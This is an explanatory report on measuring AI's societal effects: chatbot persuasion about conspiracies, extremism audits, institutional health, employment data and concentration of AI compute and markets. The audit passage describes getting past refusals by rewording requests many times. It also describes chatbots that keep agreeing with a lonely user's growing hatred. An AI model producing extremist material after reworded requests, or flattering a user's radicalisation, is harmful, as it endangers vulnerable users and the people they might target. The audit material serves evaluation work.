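Hackenburg and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues showed that chatbots can both weaken and strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In the 2024 experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI responded to their specific reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the 2026 experiments, people who were unsure about a theory discussed it with GPT-4o, which raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The model was much worse at promoting conspiracies when it was told to use only accurate information.

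The effect thus depends largely on what the developer or user tells the model to do. A developer can reduce the danger by training models to stay accurate, but someone could remove that training from an open-weight model. Belief in a conspiracy theory is also only loosely connected to violence, since most believers never attack anyone.

Auditors test whether a model will produce extremist material by asking it for items such as recruitment posts or a manifesto praising an attack, and counting how often it complies. In an early audit in 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-3 could imitate extremist writing convincingly when given a few examples. Developers have since trained their models to refuse such requests, so audits now have to include disguised requests, long conversations and several languages.

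A high refusal rate can be misleading. If a model refuses 99% of reworded requests, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Audits should also check for excessive refusals, because content moderators and historians need help with the same texts.

A chatbot that spends weeks agreeing with a lonely user's growing hatred may be more dangerous than one that writes propaganda, which extremist groups already have plenty of. To test for this, an auditor can play a user who becomes more extreme over many conversations and record whether the model agrees, changes the subject or argues back. This wouldn't show how a real person would respond to the chatbot, and researchers can't ethically try to radicalise volunteers to find out.

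### From attitudes to institutions

These changes in attitude don't measure the health of an institution. If a chatbot moves 3% of voters from one candidate to another and the loser concedes, elections still work. A country's average opinions could also stay the same while threats drive its election officials to resign.

Some survey questions come closer, such as whether people would accept defeat, or whether they would support closing polling stations in areas that favour the other side. Trust in elections is another useful measure, and AI can raise it. Shortly before the 2024 US election, AI-written explanations of false election rumours reduced registered voters' confidence in the rumours and increased their trust in the election. Higher trust is a benefit only if the election is trustworthy, so researchers need to read surveys alongside records of what institutions do.

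| Institution | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Losing candidates who reject certified results; officials who resign after threats | Depends heavily on a few politicians |
| Courts | Rulings against the government that it obeys | One defied ruling may matter more than a hundred obeyed |
| Legislatures | Major laws that receive full debate and committee review | Procedures differ between countries |
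| The press | Towns with a reporter who covers the local council | Counts reporters, not the quality of their work |

Expert ratings, such as those of the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg, combine many such signs and allow comparisons between countries over decades. But the ratings change slowly, and experts who read alarming news about AI may lower them for that reason alone.

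None of these measures shows how much of a decline is due to AI. A platform could help measure AI's share by introducing a new political feature in randomly chosen regions first. If the company shared the data, researchers could then compare threats against officials or acceptance of election results in regions with and without the feature.

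## Employment data

Job loss is easier to measure than damage to a court or a parliament, because tax offices, statistical agencies and payroll companies record who works, for how long and for what pay. But these records rarely include which employers use AI. Economists therefore estimate what share of each occupation's work AI could do, then compare employment in occupations where that share is high with employment in those where it is low.

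### How economists score exposure

Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. In a widely used method from 2024, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In their middle measure, a task counts as one if the model alone could save that much time, as half if it would need extra software, and as zero otherwise.

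Suppose a claims clerk has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could halve the time for four of them, such as summarising customers' letters. It could do the same for another four if it had access to the insurer's records. It can't help with the last two, which involve visiting damaged homes. The clerk's exposure score is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

This score does not mean that 60% of clerks will lose their jobs. As in the task model, cheaper claims handling might bring in more customers, and the insurer might not trust the software or know how to use it. The same caution applies to a common global estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at about 60% in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. A job is exposed if it includes tasks that AI could technically do or assist with.

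Other scores use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks. In the index's January 2026 edition, Anthropic also weighted each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job. The ranking of occupations changed because Claude failed more often at tasks that take people a long time. Data entry keyers remained highly exposed, since Claude was good at much of their work.

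### How the comparison works

Economists compare the change in jobs exposed to AI with the change in other jobs over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences. The second group is meant to show what would have happened to exposed jobs without AI. In this invented example, both groups start with 100 jobs.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed jobs | 100 | 94 | −6% |
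| Less exposed jobs | 100 | 108 | +8% |
| All jobs | 200 | 202 | +1% |

If the exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would be 108 of them. There are 94, which is 13% fewer (1 − 94 ÷ 108). A journalist could accurately report a 13% relative decline even though the number of exposed jobs has fallen by only 6% and total employment has risen.

The 13% measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate and AI did not affect the less exposed jobs. The second condition fails if AI causes people to move between the groups. Suppose there would have been 100 exposed jobs and 102 less exposed jobs without AI, but because of AI, six people have less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. There are now 94 exposed jobs and 108 others. AI has removed 6% of exposed jobs and no jobs overall, but the relative decline is still 13%.

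### Young workers in American payroll records

The most closely watched study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They analysed records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured the change in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

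| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |

The relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs is 19% (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10), up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations, which include software development and customer service, show no comparable decline.

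Whether job loss is a societal-scale harm depends on the number of jobs lost as well as the percentage. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if these jobs would have grown by 10% without AI, the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). This is far from mass unemployment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy.

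The gap comes mainly from slower hiring. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts, and 30 leave each year for promotions or other jobs. If the bank hires only 20 replacements, it has 90 analysts a year later without having laid anyone off. An assessor who counted only layoffs would miss this kind of decline. In the ADP data, young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and their departure rate has fallen at least as much as that of young workers with little exposure. There may be some layoffs outside the ADP data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

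The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work. The economists' tentative explanation is that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge from experience. A junior accountant may mainly know the rules for recording an expense, while a senior one also knows which clients tend to hide their losses.

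They found little difference in basic pay between more and less exposed jobs. However, their figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which are an important part of pay in many of the most exposed jobs.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Remote work may also make employers less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for all three factors. The table compares employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed groups, using firms with records back to 2018.

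| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Suitability for remote work (two measures) | −15 and −17 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| Interest rates, education and remote work together | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because some of the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, have little exposure to AI. Education explains up to half, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The true effect could lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted figures, or outside that range if the economists have missed another cause.

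Employers also hired heavily for office jobs early in the pandemic and may have been correcting for this later. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The fall had roughly cancelled the earlier rise by November 2022. If employers were only correcting for the boom, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. Leaving out technology firms, which were prominent in the hiring boom, makes little difference.

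Researchers disagree about how much of the link with AI is due to remote work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained, so the choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement.

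The gap is much smaller in a national survey, which is a more serious problem. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey result was consistent with no gap. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where AI-exposed jobs grew faster than others in the survey. ADP's clients in the sample tend to be large firms, and young people may have found similar work at smaller ones. The Census Bureau also changed how it estimates immigration in 2024, which makes its totals harder to compare over time.

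There is strong evidence that something has reduced hiring of young people in office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause. The 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Exposure scores indicate where firms could use AI, but not whether they do. To measure actual use, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They invited 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark then linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

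The economists compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the results were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of daily users. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at the same rates as other workplaces.

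AI did change the work itself. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of it, rising to 17% where employers promoted its use. Some of these workers checked AI's output or wrote rules for using it. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The new tasks are early evidence of the reinstatement effect in the task model, although the survey doesn't show whether those tasks will last as AI improves.

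Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had fallen in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it had in the United States. But the firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. If firms were replacing beginners with AI as they adopted it, those firms should have cut hiring the most.

This is good evidence against AI as the direct cause, at least up to 2024, but a comparison between firms can miss effects on a whole market. If one insurer adopts AI, cuts its prices and keeps all its clerks, a rival without AI could lose customers and stop hiring. AI would then have reduced employment at the firm that didn't adopt it. Firms might also postpone hiring because they expect to adopt AI later. And the comparison group included AI users, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers neither encouraged nor supplied them.

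### Why national studies find so little

Most studies that look at all workers together find no clear effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite several, including a 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. The Budget Lab tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes and compares this with earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. For example, if clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the mix would have changed by 2 percentage points. This method can detect a broad upheaval without exposure scores, but it would miss a loss of jobs among young clerks if older clerks gained as many.

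The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, tested several possible effects on workers using five measures of exposure to AI, and also found no widespread harm (EIG, 2025). Testing several outcomes is sensible because employers can respond to AI by changing hours or pay, not just the number of jobs. With many tests, however, a few results may look significant by chance, so one alarming result would be weak evidence unless other tests showed similar harm.

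A study's timing also affects its results. The Danish records end in December 2024, before most firms had AI agents that could finish long tasks alone. The ADP records continue for another 18 months, during which the American gap kept growing. Differences between the countries are a weaker explanation, since Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones.

Freelance work can change faster than employment, because clients can stop buying it without laying anyone off. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. A British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for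 junior positions.

The kind of task AI takes over also affects whether workers lose jobs or pay. If AI does the expert part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall. If it does the simple part, the job becomes more specialised, and fewer people may do it for higher pay. A study therefore has to measure both employment and wages to detect the harm in each case.

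### Records of how people use AI

AI companies learn what people are doing with their models far sooner than statistical agencies do. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index covered a million conversations from one week in February. Coding was the largest use of the Claude app, at 35%. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use, down from 24% three months earlier, which suggests that people were using Claude for a wider range of work.

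The Anthropic Economic Index separates automation, where a user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of businesses' use through its programming interface, compared with about 50% in the Claude app. Companies use the interface to build Claude into their own software, so its data may be a better early sign of which tasks they are automating. But Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in both the interface and the app by February 2026, so use was not moving steadily towards automation.

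A high share of automation doesn't mean that jobs are disappearing. If a shop owner has Claude translate a menu that nobody would have paid a translator for, the index counts an automated task, but no translator has lost work. The records also cover only one company's customers. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that surveys can cover every chatbot and include people who don't use any, and that researchers can link the answers to pay and hours. Anthropic (2026) began surveying its users in April about how AI was changing people's work and opportunities. The survey adds information about users' experience, but not about people who lost their jobs and never used Claude.

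### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff announcements are among the fastest sources of data on job loss. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. The number of cuts that employers attribute to AI has varied greatly from month to month in 2026.

| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
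|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

Announced AI layoffs were more than 16 times higher in November 2026 than in October, when they were low. The total for January to November was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's figures. This was 160% more than in the same period of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41% from a year earlier to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

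Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Challenger's Andy Challenger as saying that insurers and consumer product makers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. If AI-related cuts keep spreading across industries, displaced workers will find it harder to move to an unaffected one.

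These counts can overstate or understate the jobs lost to AI. A company with falling sales may attribute layoffs to AI because it would rather tell investors that it has become more efficient. A company may also lay people off to pay for AI that doesn't yet do their work. But the counts leave out vacancies that employers never advertise, which the ADP data suggest account for most of the effect. Some announcements describe plans that are years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

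Employers laid off about 1.6 million Americans in September, according to official figures reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Cuts attributed to AI have averaged about 13,000 a month this year, less than 1% of the September total. New claims for unemployment benefits were near record lows in early November, but hiring was slow, so people looking for work had difficulty finding it.

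*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a broader estimate by Goldman Sachs economists, whose model put AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries as of June. At that rate, the loss would be about 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of American payroll jobs. The effect would have to grow considerably to reach the 10 million lost jobs that economists forecast for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, since reaching that number at the June rate would take about 75 years.

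Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend since 2022. These jobs support the economy, but they are temporary, and few graphic designers who lose their jobs can quickly become electricians. Net employment figures can therefore be good even when many people lose their careers.

AI may cause more job losses in the next recession than it has so far. Goldman's economists point out that routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Firms may delay reorganising while business is good, then replace people with machines when they have to cut costs. Goldman estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. The historical pattern is well established, but nobody has yet observed a recession with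 today's AI. One early warning came in December, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that payrolls had fallen by 6,000 in November, while forecasters had expected a rise of 90,000. A single month's figure is weak evidence about AI's effects, and the bureau often revises its figures.

Older workers may suffer most if dismissals increase. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest after losing an exposed job, and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the ADP results, because older people can have more to lose from a dismissal even though young people have more trouble getting a first job.

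### What a developer can learn before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in January 2027 that can handle an insurance claim from the first phone call to the payment. Employment data can help the developer decide where to look for harm. The American payroll records suggest that the model would affect trainee clerks before experienced ones, and that vacancies would fall before dismissals rose. The developer can also record current employment and hiring among claims clerks as a baseline.

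The data can't show how the new model will affect employment, because they reflect employers' responses to earlier models. Firms may have kept their clerks in 2025 because AI could read a claim but not settle it. If the new model can settle claims, the fact that firms kept their clerks then is weak evidence that they will keep them now. Laboratory tests of the model on real claims would show which tasks it can do. But Bengio and colleagues caution that such tests may not reliably predict effects on jobs or wages, which also depend on how employers use a model.

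The evidence would also arrive late, because insurers might take a year to reorganise their offices and official statistics take time to collect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their August 2026 update, the newest American Community Survey available was from 2024. The developer might have released several more models by the time the effects of the first one appeared in national data.

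It would also be difficult to separate the effect of one company's model on jobs from that of another's. An insurer might use one model for telephone calls, a second for documents and a third for detecting fraud, and change suppliers halfway through the year. Its payroll records would show only that it employed fewer clerks. In the ADP data, researchers can't even tell which firms use AI, because the firms are anonymous. A developer can see which customers use its model to handle claims and how often a person takes part, but it would still need those customers' hiring records to connect that use to jobs.

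Because of these limits, a developer can't treat the lack of measured job losses as proof that a new model is safe for workers, or use the 19% gap as a forecast for its own product.

### Proposals for faster measurement

Some faster data already exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP payroll data to track employment by age and exposure to AI, so an assessor can check each month whether the gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs is growing. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about every two weeks whether they use AI. According to Lichtenberg, 25% of workplaces now do, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so older answers aren't directly comparable.

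*AI and the Labor Market*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, recommends that the US Department of Labor improve its tracking of AI and the workforce. The institute believes that AI's net effect on employment so far, if any, is probably positive, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the need for better data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal source as frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Such records would show whether young people missing from ADP's firms have found work elsewhere, but researchers would also need to know which firms use AI, and for what, to tell whether AI was responsible. Denmark has shown that a statistical agency can link this information while protecting people's identities, but its surveys were only annual.

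Bengio and colleagues suggest collecting data on adoption, employment and wages once AI systems are in use, and note that researchers know much less about the jobs AI creates than about those it replaces. AI companies could help by giving a statistical agency confidential records of which businesses use their models and for which tasks. The agency could match these records to payrolls and publish only totals. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that affect hiring. A developer could avoid this problem by releasing a new model first to a randomly chosen group of insurers, for example. Comparing job vacancies at insurers with and without early access would still not show whether customers or jobs had moved from one group to the other.

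## Data on who owns and controls AI

AI companies mostly choose what to reveal about their chips, customers and strongest models, whereas employers have to report their payrolls to the tax authorities. Researchers fill the gaps with estimates based on financial filings, the power capacity of data centres and analysts' reports. These estimates are good enough to show that a few companies own most of the equipment, but they are much weaker evidence of who could use AI to gain power over other people.

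### What could be concentrated

A company can dominate one part of the industry and depend on others for the rest. OpenAI has about a billion users but owns very little of the hardware that serves them. The table therefore separates the main things a few companies or states could control. Its main sources are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates computing capacity. The last row comes from *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS.

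| What could be concentrated | Recent figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia has at least 80% of the world market for AI chip design | Published July 2026 |
| Computing capacity, by owner | Five American companies own 71% | End of 2025 |
| Computing capacity, by user | Five leading developers use roughly 40% to 50% | End of 2025 |
| Models | American institutions produced 55% of notable models and Chinese ones 33% | 2025 |
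| Users | OpenAI has about one billion | September 2026 |
| Revenue | Anthropic's was approaching $45 billion a year | May 2026 |
| Government projects | 67 countries back projects to rely less on foreign AI | Mid-2026 |

The figures for models, users and revenue are poor measures of concentration. A model can count as notable because it has over 1,000 citations or cost more than $1 million to train, so the count includes many models far weaker than the best. The UN panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but many of them use several assistants, so OpenAI's market share can't be calculated from its billion users.

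Revenue also differs from profit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on chips and data centres now takes up most of the operating profits of the companies building the most. Much of what customers pay for AI therefore goes to equipment suppliers. The UN panel warns that companies in such concentrated markets can charge far more than competition would allow.

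### Who owns computing capacity and who uses it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone holds a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. This unit is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated operations per second.

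These companies rent much of their capacity to others, including direct competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity each leading developer was using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
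| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers were therefore using 38% to 51% of working capacity. The rest went to smaller developers, to open-weight models and to other kinds of AI, such as software that ranks posts on Instagram.

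The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are especially wide because Epoch AI is unsure how their parent companies divide computing capacity between these laboratories, cloud customers and other uses. Estimates of how many chips exist are also uncertain, because chip makers don't consistently publish their sales. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most sales estimates is about twice the low end. To estimate who bought Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statement that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then uses analysts' reports to divide that half among them. The five owners' combined share is probably more reliable than any one owner's share.

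Estimates of a country's share of AI computing power depend on what researchers count. The UN panel reports that China has 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, based on where the machines are located. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's capacity, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Location matters most for judging which government could seize or switch off the machines, but rented capacity matters as much as owned capacity for judging who could train a powerful model.

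### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the sellers' market shares. Suppose four companies sell AI models to hospitals, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

The index approaches zero when there are many tiny sellers and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight. A market with four equal sellers has an index of 2,500, while a market where one seller has 70% of sales and three others have 10% each has an index of 5,200.

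The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, defines a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. If a merger leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, the authorities presume that the merger harms competition, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The rise is twice the product of the merging companies' shares. If the two smallest hospital suppliers merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400.

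The threshold is a policy choice. American authorities first set it at 1,800 in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in the 2023 guidelines. The chairman of the FTC, the other federal competition authority, has since confirmed that those guidelines are still in effect.

The index differs widely between parts of the AI industry. The values below are rough calculations from the shares above and from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, which reports that Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025 and Chinese chip makers 41%.

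| Market | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|
| AI chip design, worldwide | At least 6,400 |
| AI chips in China | 3,000 to 4,700 |
| Computing capacity, by owner | 1,150 |
| Computing capacity used by the five developers, as a market of its own | 2,200 |
| The same five developers, as part of all working AI capacity | 330 |

The calculation for capacity by owner uses a 25% share for Google, splits the other four companies' combined 46% equally among them, and treats the rest as held by many small owners. Five companies can therefore own 71% of a resource while the index stays well below the threshold for high concentration.

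The last two rows use the same companies and the same chips, but the index differs almost sevenfold between them because they define the market differently. (The last row assumes 16 million working H100-equivalents, with many small users sharing the remainder.) The right definition depends on what customers would accept as a substitute. A bank that wants to summarise letters could choose among dozens of models, but a laboratory that needs the best available model for original research might have two or three choices.

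The merger test also misses some ties between AI companies. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Each company now depends on a rival, but an index based on ownership does not change because neither has bought the other. Investments can also tie companies together without counting as mergers. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company.

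### Evidence that concentration may not last

Open-weight models limit what a dominant supplier can charge or demand, because a dissatisfied customer can download one and run it elsewhere. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that these models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. AISI estimates a similar lag of four to seven months for hacking skills. A hospital that can accept a model a few months behind the best therefore has an alternative to the leading companies, provided it can get enough chips to run the model.

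New suppliers have also gained ground. Nvidia once claimed 95% of the Chinese chip market, which implies a concentration index of at least 9,025. American export controls and Chinese pressure on data centres to buy domestic chips caused much of the decline in Nvidia's dominance, so that decline is weak evidence that ordinary competition would reduce concentration elsewhere. Among developers, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. The lead in this industry can change hands, although Anthropic was already one of the largest companies.

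Rivalry between states makes a single worldwide monopoly less likely. The American share of notable models fell from 64.5% in 2024 (Bengio et al.) to 55% in 2025, while China's rose from 24% to 33%. Chinese models now also compete with American ones as the starting point for other governments' projects. But one company could still dominate within each of two rival states, and citizens there would then gain little from the rivalry.

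AI chips have typically given buyers about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, which helps newcomers. But demand grew so fast in early 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. Large developers can sign contracts for capacity years ahead, while small ones may have to pay the current price.

### Evidence that concentration may grow

Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A company with a billion users could recover $1 billion at $1 per user, while a newcomer with 10 million users would need $100 from each. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that large companies can also use data from their customers to improve later models, and that they often buy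 promising smaller rivals.

The two largest independent developers are also growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they started with 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

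That scenario illustrates how quickly shares can change, but limited funding may prevent it. The large cloud companies are on course to spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Once two developers used most of the world's computing capacity, they could keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry's capacity quadrupled too, and Epoch AI thinks this would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. If capacity grows more slowly, smaller developers may have time to catch up, or the leaders may keep their existing shares.

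Public data also leave out the models that companies don't release. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell. The UN panel adds that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Withholding a dangerous model keeps outsiders from misusing it, but it also gives a few people sole use of it.

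The four-month gap compares open models only with closed models that outsiders can test. If the leading company's best internal model were six months ahead of its public one, open models would be about ten months behind the internal model. Nobody outside the companies has published a reliable measure of the gap between internal and public models, so an assessor can't tell whether it is growing.

### Attempts to measure political power

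The UN panel links concentrated AI capacity to weaker democratic accountability and to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to supervise it. The panel does not measure either effect. The closest thing to a measure is the CNAS index of "sovereign AI" projects, through which governments try to rely less on foreign suppliers. The index listed one project in January 2023 and 184 by mid-2026.

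This count shows how many governments worry about dependence, but not how dependent they are. About 40% of the countries have only one project, and some projects are not yet running. A government with no projects might have strong private suppliers at home or depend entirely on foreign ones.

Most model projects that have disclosed which existing model they adapted used a foreign one, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American. About 40% of all model projects now start from scratch, but their models are far behind the best. Roughly two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. Smaller models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one to translate confidential documents, and it translates them better than one of Meta's models does.

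Recording how long each essential service could continue without its AI supplier, and how long a replacement would take, is more useful than counting American models. Suppose one tax office runs a downloaded open-weight American model on its own computers, while another sends its documents to an American company's service. Both would be counted as using an American model, but if that company or the US government cut off access, the first office could carry on without updates and the second would have to stop.

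Such a measure would also have to cover governments that control suppliers. CNAS (2026) points out that data centres built and run by local companies still rely on chips, models and cloud services under American control, and that many countries fear the US government will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. CNAS wants the United States to become other countries' preferred AI partner, so it has a reason to stress these fears, but the dependence on American chips is well documented. The US government's ability to block exports gives it power over AI that market shares do not show.

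Lobbying records can show what companies spend to influence officials, but they can understate the influence of a company that a ministry can't do without, because it may need to spend very little. Records of surveillance software purchases can show which police forces are able to track people automatically, but not whether they track burglars or opposition politicians, which depends on warrants, courts and journalists.

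### A topic that left the International AI Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the 2025 edition each had a section on market concentration, which also covered the danger of many sectors relying on one model. The 2026 edition has no such section, although India's technology minister lists concentration of power among the report's subjects in a foreword.

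Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. They give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics they no longer cover, but don't list market concentration, whose section is also gone. Some of its material remains in a chapter on institutional problems, including the rising cost of training and the reliance of many sectors on a few models. The section's removal is not evidence that the risk has fallen. The UN panel devotes a section to market concentration and plans a fuller assessment in 2027.

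### Market share and accountability

Market share shows who sells AI, but not who could use it to escape accountability. An interior minister could buy a modest AI service, use it to identify critics in the civil service and dismiss them. The ministry would have no share of the AI market, and its purchase would be too small to affect any company's share. A chip designer with 80% of its market, by contrast, may still obey court orders, pay fines and lose customers when it behaves badly.

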